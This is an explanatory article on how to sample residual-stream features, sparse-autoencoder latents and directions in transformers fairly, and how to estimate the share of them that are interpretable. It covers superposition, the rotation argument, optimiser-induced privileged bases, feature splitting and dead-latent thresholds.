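# How interpretable randomly chosen features in transformer residual streams are, and how to sample them fairly

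## Residual streams, features and the reason to sample at random

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers, by finding parts of the network that people can understand. Most recent work in the field concerns transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, and much of it studies one place inside them, the residual stream. Papers usually show a handful of units with a clear meaning. These examples don't show what the other units are like, and a large model can have millions of them. Researchers can examine a random sample to find out, but the results depend a good deal on how they choose the sample and how they examine it.

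### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention blocks move information from one token to another. MLP blocks process each token separately and contain the units usually called neurons.

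The blocks do not pass their results straight to one another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a single running vector at each token, the residual stream, from which every block takes its input and to which every block adds its output. After $k$ blocks the stream at a token is

$$x_k = e + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_k$$

where $e$ is the embedding and each $o$ is what one block added. The stream does no processing of its own. At the end the model converts the last value of $x$ into a score for every possible next token.

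The residual stream has a few hundred coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each coordinate is called a channel. A direction is any vector $d$ of length one, and the dot product $d \cdot x$ measures how far the stream vector $x$ points along $d$. A channel is a direction with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A unit, meaning a channel or a direction, has one number per token, called its activation. It "activates on" a stretch of text when its activation there is well away from zero. To guess what a unit stands for, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the unit's activation at every token, and read the passages where it was high or low.

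Channels may be especially hard to interpret because the stream has far fewer of them than there are neurons writing to it. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream carries the output of 25 such blocks, which together have 100 times as many neurons as it has channels. Elhage and colleagues expected vectors that compress this much output to be unusually hard to interpret.

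### Why one unit may respond to several concepts

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to a single coherent concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron, in the MLP layer of a small transformer, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

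The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It starts from the hypothesis that each concept has its own direction, so that an activation vector is a weighted sum

$$x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n$$

with $a_i$ the strength of concept $i$ at that token. If there are more concepts than coordinates, they cannot each have a coordinate to themselves. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) puts this down to the pigeonhole principle, and illustrates it with three colours in a space of two dimensions.

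The extra concepts can fit because, although a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The drawback is interference, which means that when one concept is present, others appear to be slightly present too. Interference does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most text, because then two of them seldom occur together.

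Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed this in very small networks trained on artificial data. They gave a network five concepts of varying importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

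If one corner of the pentagon lies on the first axis, the five concepts have first coordinates of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The first channel therefore responds to all five concepts, and the second responds to four. Someone who picked either channel at random and read the texts that activate it would see a mix of concepts, even though each concept has a definite direction. Reading along a concept's own direction works much better. When one concept is present at strength 1, its own direction gives 1, its two neighbours' directions give 0.31 and the far two give −0.81. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the far two and leaves only the 0.31s as noise. The paper described it as very unclear how much of this carries over to full-sized models.

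A neuron can become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because training minimises loss, the neuron ends up firing for two concepts. They concluded that sparse activations alone would not produce monosemantic neurons, which is a reason for caution about any architecture designed to make units interpretable.

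### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that nobody knows in advance, one can try to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that attempts this. It takes an activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one token, and works in two steps:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a longer list $f(x)$ of numbers that are zero or positive. Each number is the activation of one latent, a unit of the SAE. The decoder rebuilds $x$ as a sum of latent directions, the columns of $W_{dec}$, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Some papers subtract the decoder bias from $x$ before encoding, which is equivalent to changing the encoder bias.

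Suppose the residual stream has three channels and the SAE has four latents. The concepts are made up, and $b_{dec}$ is zero. At one token, the stream vector is $x = (3,\ 3,\ 0.2)$.

| Latent | Encoder row | Bias | Before ReLU | Activation | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Chess | (−1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Tax law | (1, 1, 0) | −3 | 3 | 3 | (1, 1, 0) |
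| Dates | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |

Only the tax-law latent is active, and the reconstruction is 3 × (1, 1, 0) = (3, 3, 0), which omits the small third number. For a token of French text with $x = (3, 0, 0)$, the French latent is 3 and the others are zero. The latents therefore distinguish French from tax law, but the first channel does not, because its value is 3 in both cases.

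Nobody writes these weights by hand. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic, by minimising the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes activity. In the example, the French and chess latents at 3 each would rebuild (3, 3, 0) just as well, but at a penalty of 6λ against about 4.2λ for the single tax-law latent. The pressure is towards few active latents per token. The largest SAE in that study had 33,554,432 of them, and on average fewer than 300 were active at once.

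Neither term in the training objective refers to human concepts. Researchers hope that sparse latents will also be understandable, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that many different sparse decompositions can score about equally well on such an objective. Researchers therefore have to check after training whether each latent means anything to a person, and there are far too many latents to check them all.

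### Existence and prevalence

Researchers call almost any unit they try to interpret a feature, whether it is a channel, a direction or a latent. It is easy to confuse the claim that interpretable features exist, which requires only one feature that makes sense, with the claim that the typical feature is interpretable, which depends on the proportion of all features that make sense.

One interpretable latent is enough to establish the existence claim, however long the search took, but hand-picked examples are weak evidence for the prevalence claim. A hundred interpretable latents picked out of 33,554,432 prove only that at least 0.0003 percent are interpretable, and the true share could be anything from there to 100 percent. If someone instead drew a hundred at random and seventy made sense, the true share would very probably lie between 60 and 80 percent. The random sample supports this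 estimate because a latent's chance of being drawn doesn't depend on whether it makes sense.

Careful papers separate the claim that some latents are interpretable from the claim that the typical latent is. Bricken and colleagues call their detailed studies of single latents an existence proof and say that they cherry-picked those latents. They argue in a separate section that the typical latent is interpretable. They cherry-picked because a latent's behaviour is easy to measure when a short program can recognise what it responds to, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence, whereas text about fantasy games is much harder to define. Templeton and colleagues likewise say that their four opening examples are not meant to be representative.

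Readers may still infer the stronger claim. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that researchers too often fail to verify that individual examples represent the phenomenon they illustrate, and warned that choosing examples by eye can lead to cherry-picking even when nobody intends it. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for interpreting the internals of networks, calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive", though it accepts chosen examples as illustrations. It also warns that cherry-picking steers the field towards methods that fail on complicated parts of a network.

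Existence proofs can still be useful. Leavitt and Morcos consider them weak evidence unless there was good reason to doubt that the thing existed. There was good reason for doubt with SAEs on large models, because before 2024 it was an open question whether the method would work beyond small transformers. Once that doubt is gone, a few more good latents add little evidence.

Prevalence also matters more for how people want to use features. A researcher tracing how a model reached an answer has to work with whichever units took part, rather than choosing them as one would for a showcase. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, hope to read a model's circuits without reference to any particular task, and they support this hope by remarking that randomly selected nodes seem "somewhat interpretable". Because that remark is a claim about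 prevalence, it needs evidence from a fair sample.

A fair sample doesn't have to be huge. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of vision models, treats a model's interpretability as a property of its whole population of features. In a pilot on 80 neurons, the full set scored 0.556. Scores for repeated random subsets of 60 varied around that value by only about 0.006, while scores for subsets of ten varied by about 0.03.

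### The choices behind a sample

Sampling features at random still requires six choices, each of which can change the result.

1. The pool decides which units the result is about, and a share measured on raw channels need not hold for SAE latents. In theory single coordinates of the stream should have no special significance, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that in practice they do.

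2. Exclusions change the denominator. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues about 65 percent of latents were dead, meaning that they never activated on a test sample of ten million tokens, so even if every live latent made sense, the share would be 100 percent without the dead ones and 35 percent with them. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which studies the output of attention blocks, leaves dead latents out.

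3. With equal chances for every unit, the draw describes the typical unit, which may differ from the units that do most of the work. Across more than 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the quarter of latents with the largest average share of total activation scored 61.8 percent on a test of monosemanticity, against 64.1 percent for the rest. The gap is small, but it runs the wrong way for anyone who hopes that the important latents are the clean ones.

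4. The examples shown for a unit can hide its other meanings. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic, Bricken and colleagues warn, to a reader who sees only the texts with the highest activations.

5. A lenient scoring rule passes explanations that are wrong. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that most latents are active on less than 0.1 percent of the data, so randomly chosen inactive text seldom contains the near misses that would expose a loose explanation. If the test passages happen to include no active text at all, as Zhang and Wang observe, any explanation gets full marks from a judge that always answers "does not fire".

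6. Without a comparison with chance, a high score may reflect the test more than the model. Automated interpretability scores can be high even on random structure, according to Joshi and colleagues, so a figure for trained features means little until the same procedure has run on features that learned nothing.

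## What the sample is drawn from: channels, directions or learned features

A researcher can sample a residual stream's channels, its directions, or the latents that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from it. GPT-2 Small, an open model from 2019 that several studies below use, has 768 channels, so a researcher can number them and draw from 1 to 768. There are infinitely many directions, so "a random direction" usually means one drawn so that every direction is equally likely. A researcher can do this by drawing each of the 768 coordinates independently from a standard Gaussian (normal) distribution, then rescaling the vector to length one. The number of latents is finite, like the number of channels, but whoever trains the SAE chooses it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small,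 ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

"A random residual-stream feature" means something different in each pool. Values along a channel or direction can be positive or negative, so researchers have to decide whether to count the positive and negative sides as one unit or two. Latents are never negative, so they don't raise that question. Some directions belong to none of the three pools, such as steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to push a model's output towards some concept. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction. They tested it on 334 steering vectors. A judge model read eight of the resulting texts for each vector and picked the right concept out of ten for 95.8 percent of the vectors. Each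 of these vectors came from texts about a known concept, so the result doesn't mean that 95.8 percent of all directions are interpretable.

### The rotation argument

Going by the architecture alone, a sample of channels should look no different from a sample of random directions. The argument has four steps.

1. Pick a rotation $R$, a matrix that turns the axes and leaves all lengths and angles as they were. The aim is to replace the stream vector $x$ with $x' = Rx$ everywhere.
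2. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, including the embedding. Each block's output $o$ becomes $Ro$, and because the stream is a sum, the whole stream becomes $Rx$.
3. Multiply every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by the reverse rotation $R^T$ on its input side. It then computes $(WR^T)(Rx) = Wx$, the same result as before.
4. Since every block receives what it received before, the model gives every next token the same score as before.

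Take a stream with two channels and the rotation

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

At some token the stream is $x = (5, 0)$, and a neuron with weights $(2, 1)$ computes 5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 10. The rotation changes the stream to $(3, -4)$ and the neuron's weights to $(2, -1)$, so the neuron still computes 3 × 2 + (−4) × (−1) = 10. If the first channel alone represented a concept before the rotation, both channels represent it afterwards, and no test of the model's behaviour could reveal the change.

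Most transformers also normalise the stream before each block uses it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its channels, and rotating the vector doesn't change that value. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, adds the condition that the same $R$ must apply to the embedding, every layer and the output matrix.

Elhage and colleagues, in their work on privileged bases, rotated a trained model in this way. Its loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by far less than the loss differs between models trained from different random starting points. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) also describes using rotation, on a chip that stores numbers in eight bits, where a few very large channels had ruined the precision of the rest. Rotating the stream's axes spread out the large values, and the chip produced the correct translation instead of garbage.

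Each channel of a randomly rotated model is a random direction of the original model. So unless something singles out the original axes, channels can't be more interpretable on average than random directions. By contrast, rotating an SAE's encoder and decoder along with the model leaves every latent's activations unchanged, so the share of interpretable latents can't change.

### What can single out the axes

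The rotation argument is only about which functions a transformer can compute. There is good evidence that training still favours some axes over others.

The usual test is kurtosis, a measure of how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme ones. For the channel values $x_j$ at one token, with mean $\mu$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{mean of } (x_j - \mu)^4}{\left(\text{mean of } (x_j - \mu)^2\right)^2}$$

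Gaussian values have a kurtosis of 3. Some papers subtract the 3 and report "excess kurtosis". If features pointed in random directions, the channel values would be roughly Gaussian, so a much higher kurtosis means that the axes are special in some way. In a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 channels, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 channels in a typical layer that reached extreme values. Kurtosis was far above 3, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

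**Normalisation** was an early candidate explanation for outlier channels, because LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm, subtracts the mean of the channels and gives each channel its own learned scale, and both operations depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model without either operation, but the extreme values were, if anything, more extreme. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, still found outlier channels after replacing the separate scales with a single one. Normalisation inside the attention blocks can affect the outliers, though. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an outlier that stayed on one channel, with an excess kurtosis of 81, in a 160-million-parameter model. Normalising the query and key vectors, which attention blocks compare to set how much each token contributes, suppressed this outlier.

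The Adam optimiser is now the main explanation. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Suppose the gradient for two weights is $(5, 0)$. Leaving out the sign and the learning rate, Adam's first step is $(1, 0)$. In the rotated axes above, the same gradient is $(3, -4)$ and the step is $(1, -1)$, which is $(1.4, 0.2)$ in the original axes. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, whereas gradient descent would move the weights by $(5, 0)$ in either case.

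*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures how a change of basis affects training on a small matrix-fitting problem. A general rotation changed Adam's final matrix by about a third of its size, while reordering the axes or flipping their signs changed nothing. Gradient descent gave the same result every time, to within rounding error.

Experiments on transformers also suggest that Adam causes a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam by elimination but did not conclude that it was the cause. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then trained the same 12-million-parameter model with two optimisers. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent plus momentum, although the gradient-descent run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul and colleagues got a kurtosis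 of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimiser RMSProp and about 3 with gradient descent. Their gradient-descent model was also the worst at predicting text, which makes that comparison less clear. In a better comparison, they rotated the gradients before Adam's averaging and also modified the attention softmax, and kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss of performance.

**Sparsity constraints** tie a model to its axes more directly. A neuron with weights $(2, 0)$ takes input from only the first channel. The rotation above changes its weights to $(1.2, -1.6)$, so it takes input from both. Almost every rotation would break a training rule that holds most weights at zero, which is why the axes matter in weight-sparse transformers. The sparsity penalty in an SAE has a similar effect on the latents, since rotating mostly zero activations would replace the zeros with nonzero values.

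High kurtosis shows that the axes are unusual, but not that each channel has a meaning. Kaul and colleagues observe that the same channels are extreme regardless of the text, and suspect that these outliers are by-products of the optimiser that represent nothing in the input. With 20 to 60 outliers among 1,280 channels, a random sample of 100 would contain only about two to five. Only experiments can show what the other 95 or so look like.

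### Five kinds of direction compared

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, put the pools side by side. Their main subject was Pythia-70M, a small open model with 512 residual channels. They compared five kinds of unit at each layer:

- single channels
- random directions
- directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most
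- directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are least Gaussian
- SAE latents, twice as many as there were channels

They used two language models to score 150 units of each kind. For each unit, they recorded activations on 50,000 64-token fragments of web text and took the 20 fragments with the highest activations. They gave GPT-4 five of these, and it wrote an explanation of what the unit responds to. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the unit's activation on each token of five more of the top fragments and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation had no predictive value.

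The latents scored far above everything else in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Single channels did no better than random directions, as expected from the rotation argument for a model whose axes have no special meaning.

The latents scored higher on average, but individual latents varied a lot. The first five latents of the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W. The one that scored −0.11 had the explanation "actions performed by a subject or object", and predictions based on that explanation were slightly worse than chance.

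Cunningham and colleagues checked two ways the comparison might have been unfair. Scoring on random fragments alone lowered all the scores, but the latents stayed ahead. Unlike PCA and ICA directions, latents have a threshold that removes weak activations, so the researchers also tried allowing only a fixed number of PCA or ICA directions to be active at each token. This closed only a small part of the gap. They also replaced negative activations with zero for channels and random directions, so they did not test channels' negative activations.

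An older experiment with human readers also found little difference between channels and random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran it in 2021 on the final layer of BERT, an early transformer, as described in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Annotators read the sentences that most activated a channel or a random direction and looked for a common pattern. They found one for 80 percent of channels and 82 percent of random directions, against 14 percent for sentences chosen at random. Because even random directions usually yield an apparently meaningful pattern, the test is a weak one for either pool.

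At least one of the baselines in the 2023 results was weak. Cunningham and colleagues ran ICA on less data than the SAEs because it was slow to converge. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, found that standard ICA software often fails on residual streams. With a million activations from GPT-2 Small, it gave an acceptable result for only two of the 12 layers, while their improved version did so for ten. On GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, they found ICA competitive with public SAEs when a simple classifier had to recognise a concept from a few units, and consistently better than PCA. The advantage of SAEs over ICA in 2023 may therefore have come partly from poor ICA. Liu and Han compared ICA only with PCA and learned dictionaries, so their findings don't bear on the 2023 result about single channels.

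The case for learned features has also weakened. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as trained ones (0.88 against 0.90).

### The learned pool changes with the training run

Researchers choose the layer, the number of latents, the type of SAE and the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. Changing any of these produces a different list of latents, so a model has no single list.

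Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched the latents of two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42 percent for SAEs with about 32,000 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and 30 percent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

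These results are for MLPs, and residual streams had even less overlap in two of the three models where Paulo and Belrose compared the sites. But other studies of the residual stream report much more agreement. Leask and colleagues found a match for 94 percent of latents between two small SAEs of 3,072 latents each. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75 percent of the time on average. Both studies compared only decoder directions, which makes matching easier. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap also falls as the number of latents grows. SAEs trained with the penalty on total activation agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active at each token.

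In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, the 75 percent average combines a majority of latents that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Latents with a perfect interpretability score were 4.5 times as common among the stable latents as among the unstable ones. Together, though, the unstable latents covered much the same region of the stream in every run, so training seems to find that region reliably but divide it differently each time.

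Two SAEs trained with different seeds could share only 30 percent of their latents and still have the same proportion of interpretable ones. Keeping only the latents that recur across seeds would probably raise that proportion. Paulo and Belrose found higher average scores for latents that recurred in more runs, but many unshared latents were interpretable too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 even though the most similar latent in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it.

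Most SAEs are trained on one layer, so a concept that persists through the residual stream may have a separate latent in each layer's SAE. Pooling a dozen of these SAEs could therefore count the concept a dozen times, where a single SAE trained on all layers might count it once. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained such an SAE in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They found that a latent was usually active at one layer for a given token, but that the layer varied from token to token.

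### Feature splitting and the percentage

A larger dictionary can also have several latents for one concept within a single layer. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting and saw it with base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. In the MLP layer of their small transformer, an SAE with 512 latents had one for base64. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three, one each for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

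Larger dictionaries do add new material. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that 657 latents in the larger SAE had no close match in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". The other 879 overlapped with latents in the smaller SAE, and some seemed to be combinations of them. In their hypothetical example, a small SAE has three latents for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each coloured shape, so a blue square activates only one, which the sparsity penalty rewards. The larger SAE has three more latents, but the network still represents the same three colours and three shapes.

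Splitting can occur even when the data has no further features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents did better on the SAE training objective than the best possible dictionary of two latents.

This affects any percentage that gives each latent one vote. If concept $i$ has $m_i$ latents, and $c_i$ is 1 when those latents are interpretable and 0 when they aren't, then

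$$\text{share interpretable} = \frac{\sum_i m_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Training a larger SAE changes the $m_i$, so the share can shift even if every $c_i$ stays the same. Suppose an SAE has 100 latents, one per concept, and 60 are interpretable. A larger SAE trained on the same activations differs only in that 20 of these latents each split into three, and each piece is as interpretable as the original latent.

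| SAE | Interpretable | Not interpretable | Share interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 100 latents | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 interpretable latents split | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 20 uninterpretable latents split | 60 | 80 | 43% |

The model and the concepts are the same in all three rows. A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that one SAE had found much better features than another.

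When a feature is split across several latents, each latent can also be harder to interpret than the whole feature. Shi and colleagues report that, in GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found a simple binary property of word position spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. If one of the 60 interpretable latents in the table were split into ten uninterpretable ones, the interpretable share would fall from 60 to 54 percent.

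The effects may partly cancel in practice, since Cunningham and colleagues found similar average scores for dictionaries smaller and larger than the stream. But a difference between two SAEs of different sizes could still come entirely from splitting. One way to check would be to group latents whose directions nearly coincide, then report both the share of groups and the share of latents that make sense.

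## Dead units, rare units and pruning

Feature splitting changes the share of interpretable latents by adding latents to the pool. Researchers also remove units from the pool before sampling, usually because the units never seem to activate. Studies use very different rules to decide which units to remove.

### Thresholds for dead and ultra-rare units

A dead unit never activates on the test text, and a live unit activates at least once. Some researchers add a class of ultra-rare units, which activate so rarely that they may do nothing useful.

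The cut-offs differ even between closely related studies. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) repeated the work of Bricken and colleagues using a different one-layer transformer and set the cut-off for ultra-rare latents 100 times as high.

| Study | Dead | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | silent on 100 million examples | active on fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 |
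| Templeton and colleagues | silent on 10 million tokens | – |
| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* | silent on 100,000 inputs | treated as dead |
| Nanda | never active | active on fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

These rules suit latents because a ReLU sets most of their activations to exactly zero. A raw residual channel is rarely exactly zero (Gao and colleagues note this for their weight-sparse transformers), so checking for channels that never activate doesn't identify the idle ones. A better test is to freeze the channel at its average value and see whether the model's predictions get worse.

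### The chance of missing a live unit

Suppose a unit fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens and the test uses $N$ tokens. Each token leaves the unit silent with probability $1-p$. If the tokens are independent, the chance that all of them do is

$$P(\text{looks dead}) = (1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

where the approximation holds because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens has $pN = 1$ in a 10-million-token test, so it has a 37 percent chance of looking dead.

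| Firing rate | 100,000 tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | under 0.01% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | under 0.01% | about 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

The label "dead" only sets an upper bound on a unit's firing rate. A unit with firing rate $p = 3/N$ would stay silent on all $N$ tokens about 5 percent of the time, so silence on $N$ tokens shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below $3/N$. This bound is 3 in 10 million for Templeton and colleagues' test, and 3 in 100,000 for a test on 100,000 inputs if each input is a single token. Bricken and colleagues report typical firing rates between one in 1,000 and one in a million, so the shorter test could miss many ordinary latents.

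Rare latents are even easier to miss because real tokens are not independent. A latent for an obscure chess opening might fire 50 times in a single article. If its average rate is still one in 10 million, such an article turns up only once in 500 million tokens, and a test on 10 million consecutive tokens misses the latent 98 percent of the time. Spreading the test over more documents helps, as in the 100-million-token set that Bricken and colleagues used to display their latents, which has only ten tokens from each context.

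Counts over a single training batch are the least reliable way to identify dead latents. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls them noisy because they often mark rare but meaningful latents as dead, and uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens instead. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would look dead two times out of three in a batch of 4,096 tokens, the size Nanda used.

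### Rare concepts and dying latents

The case for leaving out ultra-rare latents depends on their being something other than latents for rare concepts, and much of the evidence suggests that most are. When Bricken and colleagues plotted how often a dictionary's latents fire, they often saw two clusters. Almost all the latents in the more frequent cluster seemed interpretable, and almost none in the ultra-rare one did. They suspected that the ultra-rare cluster was an artefact of SAE training, and found that longer training killed more of these latents. They described such latents as de facto dead, though a count of dead latents would miss them.

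Nanda found no dead latents, but about 60 percent of the 16,384 were ultra-rare. The ultra-rare latents' encoder rows all pointed in almost the same direction, and on one input 95 percent of these latents fired together. A second SAE with a different random seed produced the same shared direction. Nanda could not work out what it meant. With the whole group removed, the reconstruction recovered 91 percent of the model's performance, down from 92 percent.

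A reader's reply to the post proposed that these latents were partway through dying. When a useless latent fires, the sparsity penalty pushes it to fire less. Its weights change only on tokens where it fires, so the rarer it gets, the more slowly it dies. Dying latents all end up with much the same encoder because training pushes each of them toward a direction that nearly all the data fails to activate. This would also explain why nobody could interpret them, since training chose the direction to keep the latent from firing, not to detect any particular text.

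Nanda found this persuasive, and I would expect most readers to as well, but one observation fits it badly.

In Nanda's run, the firing rates rose late in training, from below one in 100,000 to between one in 30,000 and one in 10,000, whereas the theory predicts that they keep falling.

A firing-rate cut-off chosen for one dictionary may not suit another. In one of Bricken and colleagues' runs, the mostly interpretable cluster centred on a firing rate of about one in 100,000, and the ultra-rare cluster on one in 10 million. Applying Nanda's cut-off of one in 10,000 to that run would have removed much of the interpretable cluster as well as the ultra-rare one.

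A better filter would use more than the firing rate. Bricken and colleagues could separate the clusters cleanly, even where their firing rates overlapped, by also measuring each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. According to the reply to Nanda, this dot product was close to 1 for frequent latents and scattered around 0 for ultra-rare ones. A latent that detects one direction and writes another is probably not reconstructing anything, however often it fires. Such a filter could keep a latent for a rare chess opening while dropping a dying latent.

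### Choosing the denominator

Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 of the 4,096 latents in their main dictionary as dead and 292 as ultra-rare, or 11 percent in all. The dead share was far larger in two of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained. The table below gives their dead rates and shows what would follow if 70 percent of the live latents in each dictionary were interpretable, which is a made-up figure.

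| Latents | Dead | Live | Interpretable | Share of all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 0.72 million | 68.6% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.73 million | 1.91 million | 45.5% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 8.2 million | 24.5% |

The last row multiplies 70 percent by the 35 percent of latents that are live. Going down the table, three correct descriptions of the same dictionaries show different trends: the share of live latents that are interpretable stays the same, the share of all latents that are interpretable falls by almost two thirds, and the number of interpretable latents grows elevenfold.

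The case for counting only live latents is that a dead latent has no activating text, so there is nothing to interpret. It also doesn't help reconstruct the stream, and nobody using the dictionary to study text will encounter it. Someone who wants to know what a latent is likely to mean when it activates should use only live latents as the denominator.

The argument for counting dead latents is that training them is part of the method and uses compute. Leaving them out can also make a bad dictionary look better than it is. Suppose two SAEs have 100 latents each. In the first, all 100 are live and 60 are interpretable. In the second, only 50 are live and 40 are interpretable. If only live latents count, the second scores 80 percent and the first 60 percent, even though the second has fewer interpretable latents and wastes half its capacity. For comparing SAEs or training methods, dividing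 by all latents is fairer, and the plain number of interpretable latents is often more useful than either percentage.

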